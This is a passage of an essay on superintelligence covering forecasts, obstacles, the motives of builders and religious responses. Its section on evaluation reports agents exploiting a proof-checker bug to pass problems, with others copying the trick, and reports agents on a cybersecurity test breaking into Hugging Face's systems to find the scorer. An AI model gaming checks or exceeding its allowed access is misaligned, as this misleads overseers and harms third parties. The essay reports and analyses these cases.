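Both could be right at different scales, and this matters more for software than for chips. With an *r* of 5, each doubling in ability needs about 15 per cent more research than the last, so progress speeds up as long as doubling the number of copies adds at least that much to their output. With an *r* of 1.2, the figure is about 78 per cent, so the extra copies have to be nearly as useful as the first ones. People who argue that a software explosion is likely therefore need evidence about how well large groups of similar programs do research, and they have little so far.

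### Four routes from AGI to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *From AGI to ASI* in June 2026 and revised it later in the year. They asked how AI might get from the level of a typical person to a level above large teams of experts, and described four routes:

| Route | How it would work | What nobody knows yet |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | More computing power, larger models and more data | How much ability the extra scale would add |
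| New methods | A different design or way of learning | What the new method would be, or when someone will find it |
| Groups | Many AGI systems work together like a company or a market | Which problems large groups solve better |
| Recursive improvement | AI systems do more and more of the research on AI | Whether the gains would accelerate or run out |

Scaling is the only route to superintelligence with a long enough record to extrapolate. One estimate combines three trends. The computing power that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms about threefold. Multiplied together, these give about 11-fold yearly growth in "effective compute", which the estimate rounds down to tenfold. Ten more years of this would multiply effective compute by ten billion, enough to run more copies of each present AI system than there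 are people. The estimate covers the amount of computation, but not whether ability would grow as quickly.

Even if frontier AI stopped improving, using it could keep getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a fixed task falls at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, a task that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could then afford work that only a few companies can pay for now.

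This is also why groups might become superintelligent even if no single system does. A company could run millions of AGI systems, copy the best ones and let them share what they learn. An AI chief executive could talk to every employee at once, so the company might not need layers of managers to relay messages. But people in successful groups usually have different skills, and it remains an open question whether thousands of copies of one model would gain much by working together.

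The paper describes three kinds of recursive improvement and compares them to human evolution. AI systems can write better code and design better chips, which resembles a change in genes. They can produce proofs, tools and training data for later systems, which resembles culture. They can also specialise, which frees resources for further specialists. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, used the cultural kind. It played against itself by searching through possible moves, and learned from the results, which improved its search in the next round. It became far better than any human before its progress levelled off. AlphaZero is evidence for both sides, since the loop took it well past the human level, but board games have exact rules and a clear winner.

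These routes don't exclude each other, so superintelligence could be more likely than any single route to it. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) mentions a similar point about AI catastrophe, that readers often treat the arguments as one chain of events when the arguments describe many separate paths. To illustrate with invented numbers, a chain of three steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of success, has only a 51 per cent chance of working. With four independent routes that each have a 30 per cent chance, the chance that at least one works is 76 per cent. The four routes to superintelligence are not independent, though. They all need a lot of computing power, so a chip shortage or a worldwide ban could affect every one.

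### What could slow progress down

Genewein and colleagues list seven possible obstacles, and for each of them something that might offset it:

| Obstacle | Why it might slow progress | What might offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | People don't write enough new text to train ever larger models | Simulations, data made by AI systems, methods that need less data |
| Resources | Investment, chips and energy can't keep growing so fast | Income from AI and greater efficiency |
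| Present methods | Large neural networks may not be enough, even for AGI | Additions to these methods, or new ones |
| Harder research | The easy discoveries go first | Large numbers of AI researchers |
| The abstraction barrier | Systems trained on human ideas may be unable to form new ones | Learning from raw data and experiments, or working in very large groups |
| Evaluation | Nobody has a general test of ability above the human level | Tests written by AI, or open-ended goals such as scientific progress |
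| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or a public backlash lead to limits | Economic and military competition |

The authors worry least about research getting harder. Training more human researchers takes years, but a company could run eighteen times as many AI researchers within hours by moving computers from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. That would increase only the amount of thinking, because the researchers would still have to share the computers on which they test their ideas. Eighteen times as many ideas would mean a long queue for those computers unless the researchers also got better at choosing what to test.

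The abstraction barrier is a stronger form of the doubt about imitation. Suppose someone trained a modern language model on as much text as today's models get, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. On this argument, the model would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. People developed these ideas slowly, by observing and experimenting. The comparison is a little harsh, since no single person could have got from that knowledge to general relativity either. A fairer test would give the model instruments and many generations of successors. Still, if new concepts have to come from experiments, the speed of experiments might limit AI progress.

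Evaluation may be the most immediate problem, because a system that improves itself needs a way to test whether a change was an improvement. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which AI agents had to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the automatic proof checker let it rewrite a hard problem as a trivial one, and other agents copied the trick. Some objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott, but they could not stop the cheating. If a self-improving system had used that checker to select which agents to improve, it would have selected the ones that cheated.

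Agents have also looked for the scoring system outside simulations. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the computers of the AI company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked.

A deliberate slowdown is what Chalmers called a defeater. Unlike most of the other obstacles, it depends on what people choose to do rather than on what they are able to build. A serious accident could lead voters and governments to accept limits they would have rejected before. But each country has a reason to continue if it expects its rivals to do so, and Genewein and colleagues think close international coordination may be unrealistic.

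### Limits that no machine can escape

Some limits would apply to any superintelligence, however people built it. Signals can't travel faster than light. Erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, and a finite space with finite energy can hold only a finite amount of information. No general method can solve certain kinds of mathematical problems, and others would take more computing than anyone could ever provide. Measurements are never perfectly precise, and small errors can make it impossible to forecast the weather far ahead.

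We can infer little from these limits about what a superintelligence could do in practice. It could never play provably perfect chess, because there are far too many possible games to search. But ordinary chess programs already beat every human while searching only a tiny fraction of them. Genewein and colleagues conclude that the known limits don't settle whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a whole brain. To rule out such feats, researchers would need to show that a problem is hard even to solve approximately, and they have few such results.

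Time may be the most important limit, since even the fastest mind has to wait for experiments on living things. Hutter distinguished an explosion in speed from an explosion in intelligence, and compared what the fast minds would experience with what human observers would see. If such minds lived in a simulated world and kept speeding up, they might notice only that the outside physical world seemed to slow down.

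### What AI research by AI looks like so far

AI systems already do work that would count as research if people did it. Genewein and colleagues cite a proof about the equations of fluid flow, hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI produced in one batch, faster ways to multiply matrices, and improvements to chip circuits. Many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI has said results without such a check could contain errors.

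The faster methods and better circuits matter most here because they feed back into AI development. AI systems also help write research code, choose settings for training runs and produce data for later models. The paper therefore says that weak forms of recursive improvement are arguably already happening. But this feedback can be weak. Suppose that programming takes 30 per cent of a research team's time, and AI does most of it, making it ten times faster. The team's work then takes 73 per cent as long as before, so the team is only about 1.4 times as fast overall.

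A better sign of a strong loop would be an increase in the yearly rate of algorithmic improvement. Genewein and colleagues report an older estimate of about threefold a year and a newer one, for modern models, of about sixfold. The two studies used different methods and tasks, so the gap may come from the measurements rather than from an acceleration. Genewein and colleagues also say that recursive improvement has no historical precedent to which a forecast could be fitted. They want researchers to track how much of AI research machines do and how much this speeds it up.

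Mathematics and programming are also unusually favourable cases for AI, because a computer can check a proof or run a program in seconds and neither field needs a laboratory. Strong results there are good evidence that AI can speed up the writing and testing of code in AI research, but weaker evidence that it can help choose which large experiments to run when each one occupies thousands of chips for weeks.

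### Forecasts and their definitions

Forecasters who seem to disagree about a date are often predicting different things. Chalmers collected several early predictions when he made his own, and Thorstad cites two surveys of AI researchers, one by Müller and Bostrom and the other by Katja Grace and colleagues. Both surveys are about ten years old, so the people who answered them hadn't seen systems like today's.

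| Forecaster | What would have to exist | When |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | A singularity, with computers that redesign themselves faster and faster | 2021 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI | 2030 |
| Chalmers, 2010 | AI at least as intelligent as the average human | Probably before 2100, but he would be surprised to see it before 2040 |
| Chalmers, 2010 | AI++, as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse | Within centuries, unless a defeater prevents it |
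| Müller and Bostrom's survey, 2016 | Human-level AI | 50 per cent chance by 2050, 90 per cent by 2070 |
| Grace and colleagues' survey, 2016 | Human-level AI, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 50 per cent chance within 40 years, 90 per cent within 100 |
| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | AGI that matches the median human at most cognitive tasks | Possibly within a decade |
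| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | ASI that outperforms large teams of experts at virtually everything | No date |

Yudkowsky's prediction, which extended the trend in computer hardware, has failed. Chalmers thought that trend was a poor guide because the main difficulty was finding the right algorithms. Chalmers may turn out to have been too cautious, since many of the largest AI organisations now aim to build AGI within the next decade. But a company's target is weak evidence about when it will succeed, and Chalmers noted that people who had just invented an AI method had a long history of making optimistic predictions.

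Researchers' answers also depend on the wording of the question. Grace and colleagues asked some people when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to perform every occupation. The questions sound almost the same, but the typical answer for occupations was more than seventy years later. A question about superintelligence leaves even more room for interpretation. Suppose one person predicted in 2025 that human-level AI would arrive within ten years, and another predicted that superintelligence would not arrive for half a century. Both would be right if a machine matched the average person in 2035 but none outperformed whole research fields until 2090.

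## 2014 to 2026: psychological and political readings of the builders' motives

How soon superintelligence arrives, if it ever does, depends partly on how hard people try to build it. In 2014 few organisations were trying. By the end of 2025 OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and the start-up Safe Superintelligence had all said they were working towards it and published their reasons. Psychologists, philosophers and political critics doubt that those reasons fully explain why the companies want to build it.

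### The reasons builders give

Nearly every company puts benefit to humanity first. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed greater abundance, a faster-growing economy and new scientific knowledge. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter from July 2025, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg put less weight on abundance and more on giving everyone a superintelligence of their own, which would help them create things, have adventures and be better friends. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, hoped in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) for better health care, cheap clean energy and an AI companion for anyone who wants one.

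Suleyman's examples mostly don't require a superintelligence. He reports that a Microsoft system solved 85 per cent of a set of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors solved at most about 20 per cent. He sees this as progress towards "medical superintelligence", which would be a narrow superhuman system. Suleyman prefers such systems because he thinks people can control them more easily.

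Profit is less prominent in the documents but still present. TechSpot noted that Meta published Zuckerberg's letter just ahead of its quarterly results. In the letter, he predicts that devices such as glasses, which can see what their wearers see, will become people's main computers, and Meta sells such glasses. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, said OpenAI was buying "huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" because it believed in universal prosperity. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* points out that Altman offers a choice between a few companies controlling superintelligence and everyone having access to it, and leaves out a market with many competing providers.

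AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to define AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. This is the most direct evidence of a profit motive, but the companies may have chosen a profit figure because a contract needs a condition that accountants can check, and they can't check whether AI "benefits all of humanity."

Suleyman rejects talk of a "race to AGI", yet he also writes of "immense competitive pressure". *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that an earlier deal with OpenAI had limited what he could do at Microsoft. *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (Axios, 2025) interprets the new team as a sign that Microsoft intended to catch up with its competitors. The timing shows when Microsoft became free to compete, but it is weaker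 evidence of Suleyman's own motives. He writes that medical diagnosis has been his passion for as long as he has worked in AI.

Companies rarely cite curiosity in their documents, perhaps because it is a weak justification for risking other people's lives. Safe Superintelligence Inc., which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, comes closest to citing it as a motive. In its short statement, the company doesn't mention any disease it wants to cure. It calls safe superintelligence "the most important technical problem of our time" and invites engineers to make it their life's work. The company also claims its business model protects it from short-term commercial pressure, but Sequoia Capital's *Safe Superintelligence* lists it as an investment, and venture capitalists eventually expect a return.

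Individual scientists have been more open about their motives. In 2015 the *New Yorker* reported a conversation in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who then worked at Google, said he expected governments to misuse AI. When someone asked why he kept doing the research, he replied that the prospect of discovery was too sweet. Suleyman, by contrast, says he doesn't want superintelligence to be "a mountain for its own sake".

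Sam Altman gave another reason in a 2015 email to Elon Musk, which became public through a lawsuit. He wrote that people almost certainly couldn't stop the development of AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google built it first. A private email written before OpenAI existed is better evidence of a motive than a public statement, although Altman was also trying to win Musk's support.

Three years later OpenAI published a charter with a promise that fits this reason. If another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. Someone who mainly wanted a safe outcome would keep the promise, but OpenAI would judge which rivals qualified, and someone who mainly wanted to win would conclude that none did. Altman's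 2026 principles don't repeat the promise, though he expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with other AGI projects on safety before going further.

Every builder can fear that a worse one will build superintelligence first, so they will race even if they are all sincere. Zuckerberg warned of rivals who would automate all valuable work and leave people living on "a dole", Altman warned of a handful of companies holding all the power, and Suleyman warned of less safe projects that might move faster than his.

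### The case for being replaced

None of these companies recommends that machines should replace people. Some researchers do, or at least think that people should accept it. The best known is Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which machines learn from rewards. In a 2023 talk and later interviews he argued for "succession", the view that machines should inherit the human role. His argument has four steps:

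1. No government or other body speaks for all of humanity.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings gain the most resources and power.

Sutton concludes that power will pass to AI or to AI-enhanced people. He thinks we should see these successors as our offspring, as Moravec did, and be proud of them.

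At most, Sutton's four steps support a prediction that machines will run the world. He needs a separate argument that such a world would be good, since something can be inevitable and still bad, as death is. The fourth step is also doubtful. Nations don't usually choose their cleverest citizens as rulers, and the best engineer in a company often works under someone else.

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research firm, is more selective. He wants a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future. It would have to be conscious and keep developing new abilities and kinds of value. Faggella opposes the present race and wants to slow down because the companies in it have no way of knowing whether they are building such a successor.

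Faggella's requirement of consciousness answers a warning Bostrom gave in 2014, that machines could create a dazzling civilisation in which nobody was conscious. Bostrom compared it to a Disneyland without children. But the requirement only works if someone can test a machine for consciousness, and scientists have no agreed test.

Suleyman objects to succession of any kind. He wants humanity to stay "at the top of the food chain" and says that humans matter more than AI. Supporters of succession call people with this attitude "speciesist", meaning that they favour their own species merely because it is their own. The physicist Max Tegmark recalls a party at which Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Musk of this.

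The accusation doesn't address a simpler objection that has nothing to do with species. Most people have not been asked whether they want successors, and they can reasonably refuse to hand over their homes and governments to machines on the same grounds that they could refuse wiser foreigners.

### Fear of death

The anthropologist Ernest Becker argued in *The Denial of Death* (1973) that people can't bear knowing they will die, so they devote themselves to things that will outlast them, such as a religion, a nation, a family or a great discovery. Superintelligence could serve this purpose by curing ageing or copying its makers' minds, as Kurzweil hopes, and by being a lasting monument to whoever built it.

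The psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon turned Becker's idea into terror management theory, which predicts that people will defend their values more fiercely just after being reminded of death. In a 1989 experiment, 22 municipal judges in Arizona set bail for a woman accused of prostitution in an imaginary case. Bail averaged $455 among judges who had first answered questions about their own deaths and $50 among the others.

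That is a huge difference from a tiny sample. Psychologists at 17 laboratories later repeated another famous experiment from this research with about 1,550 participants, and in 2022 they reported finding no effect. Defenders of the theory replied that some of the laboratories had departed from the recommended procedure. Either way, the mechanism is less well established than it seemed in the 1990s, and applying it to AI companies adds a further guess.

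Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023) came closer to the subject in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* They asked 1,007 native English speakers, recruited online, to read a story about a scientist who uploads his mind much as Moravec imagined, but with tiny injected robots instead of a robot surgeon. His body collapses and he wakes up inside the computer. The researchers chose this version so that readers wouldn't have to think about two copies of one person. Participants rated the scientist's decision on nine items from 1 to 7, and a higher average meant greater moral approval.

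| Belief about life after death | People | Average approval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing survives the body | 298 | 4.58 |
| Uncertain | 369 | 4.21 |
| Something survives the body | 340 | 3.91 |

People who felt that their lives mattered in the grand scheme of things also approved less. The correlation was −0.19, so this feeling accounts for under 4 per cent of the variation in approval. The pattern appeared in all three groups and was steepest among the uncertain, but the margins of error overlap so much that this difference may be due to chance.

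These results are roughly what Becker would have expected, because people who expect no afterlife and don't feel that their lives matter much have the most use for a technological substitute. This also fits earlier research, summarised by Laakasuo and colleagues, in which people who were more anxious about death judged mind uploading more favourably. In another experiment, reading about life extension reduced atheists' fear of death, but reading about a supernatural afterlife didn't.

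The table can also be read another way. Someone who believes in souls may think that the scientist in the story killed himself and left a program running, and so disapprove even without any fear of death. The researchers hadn't planned these particular analyses in advance and call them exploratory, and a survey taken at a single moment can't show what caused what.

This research studied members of the public, who did not have to be AI developers to take part. Participants who approved of a fictional scientist did not necessarily want to upload their own minds, let alone create a superintelligence. The group's finding that more manipulative people approve more of uploading may not apply to technology executives, because the study didn't test any.

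People who fear death can also fight it more directly. In 2023 *MIT Technology Review* reported that Altman had put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, a company that aims to add ten years to healthy human life. The investment is consistent with Becker's theory, but a wish to live longer can lead people to fund biology as well as to build superintelligence.

### Omnipotence and creation without birth

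Sigmund Freud used the phrase "omnipotence of thoughts" for the belief that wishing for something can make it happen. The psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott traced the feeling to infancy. A baby whose mother feeds it as soon as it gets hungry can feel that its wish produced the milk, and growing up means gradually learning that wishing doesn't control the world. On this reading, a superintelligence is attractive because it would bring back that early experience by giving people what they wish for without anyone else having to agree.

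Zuckerberg's glasses, which would have information about their wearers' goals and monitor their surroundings all day, fit this description fairly well. Suleyman's companion fits it less well because he wants it to challenge users when that is in their interest.

But everyone likes to get what they want. Someone who can't walk and wants a robot to fetch things is not reliving infancy. To be useful, the reading has to predict something that a wish for convenience doesn't. For example, people with a fantasy of omnipotence should prefer an obedient machine even after learning that one that argues with them gets better results.

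Other writers start from childbirth. In 1926 the psychoanalyst Karen Horney suggested that men envy women's ability to bear children and make up for it with achievements. The historian Brian Easlea applied a similar idea to nuclear weapons in *Fathering the Unthinkable* (1983). One of his examples is the physicist Edward Teller, who announced the success of the first hydrogen bomb test with the message "It's a boy". The idea obviously extends to artificial intelligence, given Moravec's "mind children" and Minsky's claim that robots will be our children. Anders's Promethean shame partly overlaps with this idea, though he thought that people were ashamed of having been born, not envious of giving birth.

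In *Artificial Knowing* (1998), the feminist scholar Alison Adam made a more modest argument that doesn't depend on claims about anyone's unconscious. She thought AI researchers had taken a certain kind of educated man as their model of a knower. They studied logic and expert knowledge and neglected bodily skills and the care of other people, much of which had been women's work. Her argument helps explain why an intellect without a body, a childhood or any dependants could look like a complete mind. It applies best to the AI of her time, when programmers wrote down experts' rules by hand.

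Birth metaphors are weak evidence that people envy childbirth. Novelists of both sexes call their books their babies, and English has the word "brainchild". A fair test would compare men who work on AGI with men in other branches of computing, because men outnumber women in both for reasons unrelated to childbirth. If such envy drove the work, women in AI should also be less keen than their male colleagues on creating new minds.

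*Study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology* (Kaj_Sotala, 2018) quotes the abstract of an earlier paper by Laakasuo's group, which covered four studies with 952 participants. People who valued purity, or who were easily disgusted by sexual matters, condemned uploading more. We would expect the opposite if the wish to leave the body came from disgust at flesh and sex.

Laakasuo thought it made sense that people who are sensitive about sex would object to uploading, because digital minds could multiply by copying themselves, as an amoeba divides, and sex would become unnecessary. This explanation, given in *Science fiction enthusiasts have a positive attitude brain uploading* (2018), a University of Helsinki press release, is a guess. The study also found that older people condemned uploading more and science fiction fans condemned it less, which suggests that familiarity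 with the idea plays a part.

### Who deserves to rule

In a 2017 essay for *Aeon*, the Cambridge philosopher Stephen Cave looked for the motive in history. He argued that Western thinkers have long treated intelligence as giving people the right to rule. Plato wanted philosophers to govern, and Aristotle thought some people were natural slaves because they could not reason fully. European colonisers later claimed to be more intelligent than the people they conquered, and in the twentieth century officials used intelligence tests to decide whom to sterilise.

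Cave thought this history explains why powerful men in the West find superintelligence so frightening. They believe the most intelligent should be in charge, and until now they have assumed this meant them. A more intelligent machine would have a better claim to power by their own standard, and might treat them as colonisers treated the people they colonised.

That account of fear among the powerful is ingenious, but ordinary people are afraid too. In a survey published in 2019, Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal described four hopeful and four fearful stories about AI to 1,078 people who were representative of the British population. Only two of the eight, in which AI makes life easier or longer, caused more excitement than concern. The stories that worried respondents included one in which AI becomes more powerful than humans.

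The eight stories came from a classification by Cave and Dihal, also from 2019, based on about 300 works of fiction and non-fiction. They found four hopes, each with a fear that appears when people lose control of what they hoped for.

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: AI keeps us healthy and alive | Inhumanity: we stop being ourselves |
| Ease: AI frees us from work | Obsolescence: nobody needs us |
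| Gratification: AI gives us pleasure and company | Alienation: we stop needing each other |
| Dominance: AI gives us power over others | Uprising: AI takes power over us |

The first three hopes all appear in the company documents. Suleyman promises medical breakthroughs and a companion to lighten the "mental load", and Zuckerberg promises adventures. Both also mention the matching fears. Suleyman, for example, says that AI companions should support human relationships and not replace them. Neither promises dominance over other people, but a company would be unlikely to advertise that. The classification is good for sorting what people say, but not for determining which hope a particular person acts on. It is also based mainly on English-speaking countries.

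Some executives may have taken their goals from novels. Boucher and McAvan (2026) note in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* that Musk, Zuckerberg, Altman and Jeff Bezos have all named Iain M. Banks as a favourite author. Banks's Culture novels describe a society with no money or billionaires, in which superintelligent machines run nearly everything and people live in comfort. Readers who tried to create that society by founding enormous private companies would be adopting only part of Banks's idea.

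### The TESCREAL thesis

In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres blamed a set of seven ideologies, which they call "TESCREAL" after their initials. Three of them, transhumanism, extropianism and singularitarianism, appear in the account of the 1990s above. The others are rationalism, effective altruism, longtermism and cosmism, which is close to extropianism. Rationalists form a community around Yudkowsky's writing on how to reason better, effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with the resources they have, and longtermists give great weight to how our actions affect the far future.

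Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the race to AGI come from twentieth-century eugenics, and that the eugenicists' racism, class prejudice and other attitudes survive among the people building AGI. Gebru and Torres say this leads the builders to make systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, and to use the language of safety to avoid accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which people can test properly, and to stop trying to build a machine that does everything.

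Some of the historical links are real. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a leading member of the British Eugenics Society. Bostrom's 2014 book discusses selecting embryos as one way to produce more intelligent people. But origins prove little by themselves, so the thesis needs evidence about what today's developers believe.

Ozy Brennan makes a different objection in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, that Torres treats anyone who accepts one of the seven ideas as if they accepted them all. Brennan grants that the label picks out assumptions many people in Silicon Valley share without noticing, for example that human minds aren't unique and that AI will largely determine the future. An outsider might need a word for these, as a medieval peasant would need the phrase "liberal democracy" to understand what Republicans and Democrats have in common.

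Torres and Gebru have both identified the investor Marc Andreessen and Yudkowsky with TESCREAL, but the two men disagree about whether to build AI. Andreessen wants to build it as fast as possible and thinks people will die if it is delayed. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research because he expects it to kill everyone. If they share the same set of ideas, something else must explain why they disagree, though the ideas may still explain why both think superintelligence matters so much.

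Globaia, which turned the paper into a visual guide, partly defends it by noting that not everyone in these movements holds all the views, and that many people who work on AI don't realise how close they are to the movements. The paper's claim is about the ideas that drive the race, not about each engineer. This is fairer, but it makes the thesis harder to test, because a developer who has never heard of extropianism no longer counts as evidence against it. Truthdig reports that Andreessen for a while called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile. He may have meant it sincerely or as a joke at his critics' expense.

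Brennan also defends longtermism against the charge that it sacrifices living people to imaginary ones. Many longtermists expect dangerous AI within decades, so they are worried about people who are already alive, and so they mostly disagree with Torres about whether that forecast is correct. This defence works better for people who want to prevent a catastrophe than for those who want to build superintelligence to bring about a glorious future.

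### Whom the story serves

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (*Noema*, December 2025), James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, asks who gains when people believe in superintelligence. He says the loudest warnings come from the people building the systems, who make themselves look indispensable by warning of disaster and justify unlimited spending by racing. He adds that this draws public attention away from harms AI already causes, such as those to warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm dictates and to people in poorer countries who look at violent images all day so that AI systems can learn to filter them.

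He also argues that forecasters keep predicting human-level AI in five to twenty years because that is soon enough to justify investing now but far enough away that nobody has to answer for the prediction yet. But ordinary optimism would produce the same pattern, and it did in the 1960s, when Good had no financial stake in his forecast.

O'Sullivan's main evidence about motives is the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023. The board dismissed Altman over concerns about his honesty. Staff signed a letter threatening to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within days. O'Sullivan concludes that the company was always about profit and never about saving humanity. The staff did have money at stake, because a planned share sale would have valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. But they may also have believed that Altman was the best person to lead a project they cared about, which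 would have led them to sign the same letter. The independent directors who dismissed him owned no shares, so at least a few people at OpenAI acted against its commercial interest.

Someone can benefit from a story without that being why people tell it. Umbrella sellers gain from forecasts of rain, but that doesn't make the forecasters dishonest. Yudkowsky was warning about superintelligence years before anyone could make a fortune from it.

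O'Sullivan's claim about distraction is easier to check. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025, in which some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to human survival. The headlines made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation and other present harms, which concerned them more throughout. This is good evidence about the public, but O'Sullivan's legal examples are about lawmakers, who have limited time and might be easier to distract. One of those examples, an American executive order with special duties for the largest models, was out of date because President Trump had revoked it in January 2025.

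Critics made a similar charge in April 2026, when Altman said that superintelligence would require something like Roosevelt's New Deal. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) reported their view that OpenAI's policy ideas were a cover for "regulatory nihilism". A company that calls for a new social contract can look public-spirited while avoiding ordinary rules that would apply sooner.

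### The simpler explanation

Perhaps companies are trying to build superintelligence simply because they expect to make a great deal of money from it, and hurrying because their competitors might get there first. The same explanation works for railways and mobile phones, and it requires no theory of the builders' psychology. It also accounts for details that the psychological and political readings don't explain, such as why Microsoft formed its superintelligence team in November 2025 and not a year earlier.

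Financial motives explain the early years less well. When DeepMind's founders were looking for money in 2010, few investors expected AGI to be profitable. The founders approached Peter Thiel through the Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute, and he became an early backer. People who joined the field then probably had to believe in the goal. People who join now may do so only for the salary, so belief could explain why the founders do this work but not why most of their staff do.

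Each explanation predicts something that researchers could look for:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Companies drop superintelligence when narrower products earn more | They pursue it for years at a loss with no prospect of a return |
| Fear of a worse builder | They slow down once they can verify that rivals have done so | They keep racing under an agreement they can verify |
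| Fear of death | AGI developers fear death more than similar engineers, and the most fearful are the keenest | The two groups don't differ |
| Ideology | Believers accept lower pay to work on AGI | Companies without believers pursue it just as eagerly |
| Political advantage | Executives talk about superintelligence most when regulation threatens | They support rules that would hurt their own companies |

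Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reports that Microsoft will put human control ahead of maximum capability, and that Suleyman called acceleration at all costs a "crazy suicide mission". Microsoft gives up nothing by promising this while it is behind its rivals. The promise would be much better evidence of its motives if Microsoft had a stronger system ready, held it back because people couldn't control it, and lost customers to a less careful company.

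## 2015 to 2026: religious uses and religious criticism of superintelligence

Religion is involved in debates about superintelligence in several ways that people often confuse. A few people expect a future AI to be a god and want to worship it. Scholars of religion study how people talk about AI, whether or not they approve of it. Churches and religious thinkers judge the attempt to build superintelligence by their own teachings, and some of them condemn the worship of AI.

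### Levandowski's church

In 2015 Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had worked on self-driving cars at Google, filed papers for a religious organisation called Way of the Future. It got little attention until *Wired* reported on it in September 2017. An essay from the University of Chicago Divinity School quotes its stated purpose, to "develop and promote the realization of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence" and to improve society by worshipping it. When Solon (2017) covered the organisation in the *Guardian*, Levandowski was at the centre of a legal battle between Uber and Google's sister company Waymo. According to *The Churches of Artificial Intelligence* in The Revealer, he wrote bylaws that kept him as leader until he resigned or died.

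Levandowski told *Wired* that the coming AI would "effectively be a god", though not one that causes hurricanes. He asked what else people could call something a billion times smarter than the smartest human.

Aquinas would have called a superintelligence an angel, or at least closer to an angel than to God. In his view, no amount of intelligence could turn a created mind into the creator of everything. An AI that depends on electricity is even further from being that creator. Levandowski's idea of a god is closer to the ancient Greek one, since Greek gods were born and could be tricked. Even under that definition, great intelligence alone is not a reason to worship something.

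TechCrunch reported in 2021 that Levandowski had closed the church at the end of 2020 and given its money, about $175,000, to a civil rights fund. He may have lost interest, but he had also gone through bankruptcy and a criminal conviction that year. DailyAI's *Levandowski relaunches his “Way of the Future” AI church* (2023) reports that he revived it in November 2023 to help people form a "spiritual connection" with AI. He still called it a church because he thought AI would meet many of the expectations that religions have.

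Other technology executives have used the word "god" more loosely. In 2023 Elon Musk said in a television interview that Google's co-founder Larry Page had wanted to build a "digital god". The claim is second-hand, and Musk was a rival who had fallen out with Page. Later that year an interviewer asked Musk about lawsuits over the writing that companies use to train AI. He answered, mostly as a joke about slow courts, that there would be a digital god by the time the cases were decided, and people could ask it.

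In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, objected to AI leaders who sound like prophets leading their people to salvation. He thought it dangerous to describe practical goals in religious terms, though he took his title from a poem in which machines watch over everyone.

### Blessed by the algorithm

Noble and Geraci had compared religious writing with the work of inventors and scientists. Singler (2020), in *Blessed by the algorithm*, looked at how ordinary people talk instead. Beth Singler, an anthropologist then at Cambridge, found 181 tweets from September 2014 to October 2019 that used the phrase in her title, and sorted them by hand into seven types:

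| Subject of the tweet | Number |
|---|---|
| Success or failure of something a user had posted | 31 |
| Good or bad recommendations, for example of music | 19 |
| Success or failure in a gig-economy job | 33 |
| A general feeling of being blessed | 54 |
| Openly religious language | 15 |
| Complaints | 7 |
| Science fiction | 3 |
| More than one of these | 19 |

Including the mixed tweets, 26 of the 181, or about 14 per cent, added openly religious language to the phrase, such as mentions of altars or prayer. The busiest month was March 2018, when a Twitter executive repeated a remark by a Lyft driver who'd had a great day and felt blessed by the algorithm. Singler found only seven tweets from the whole period about being cursed by the algorithm.

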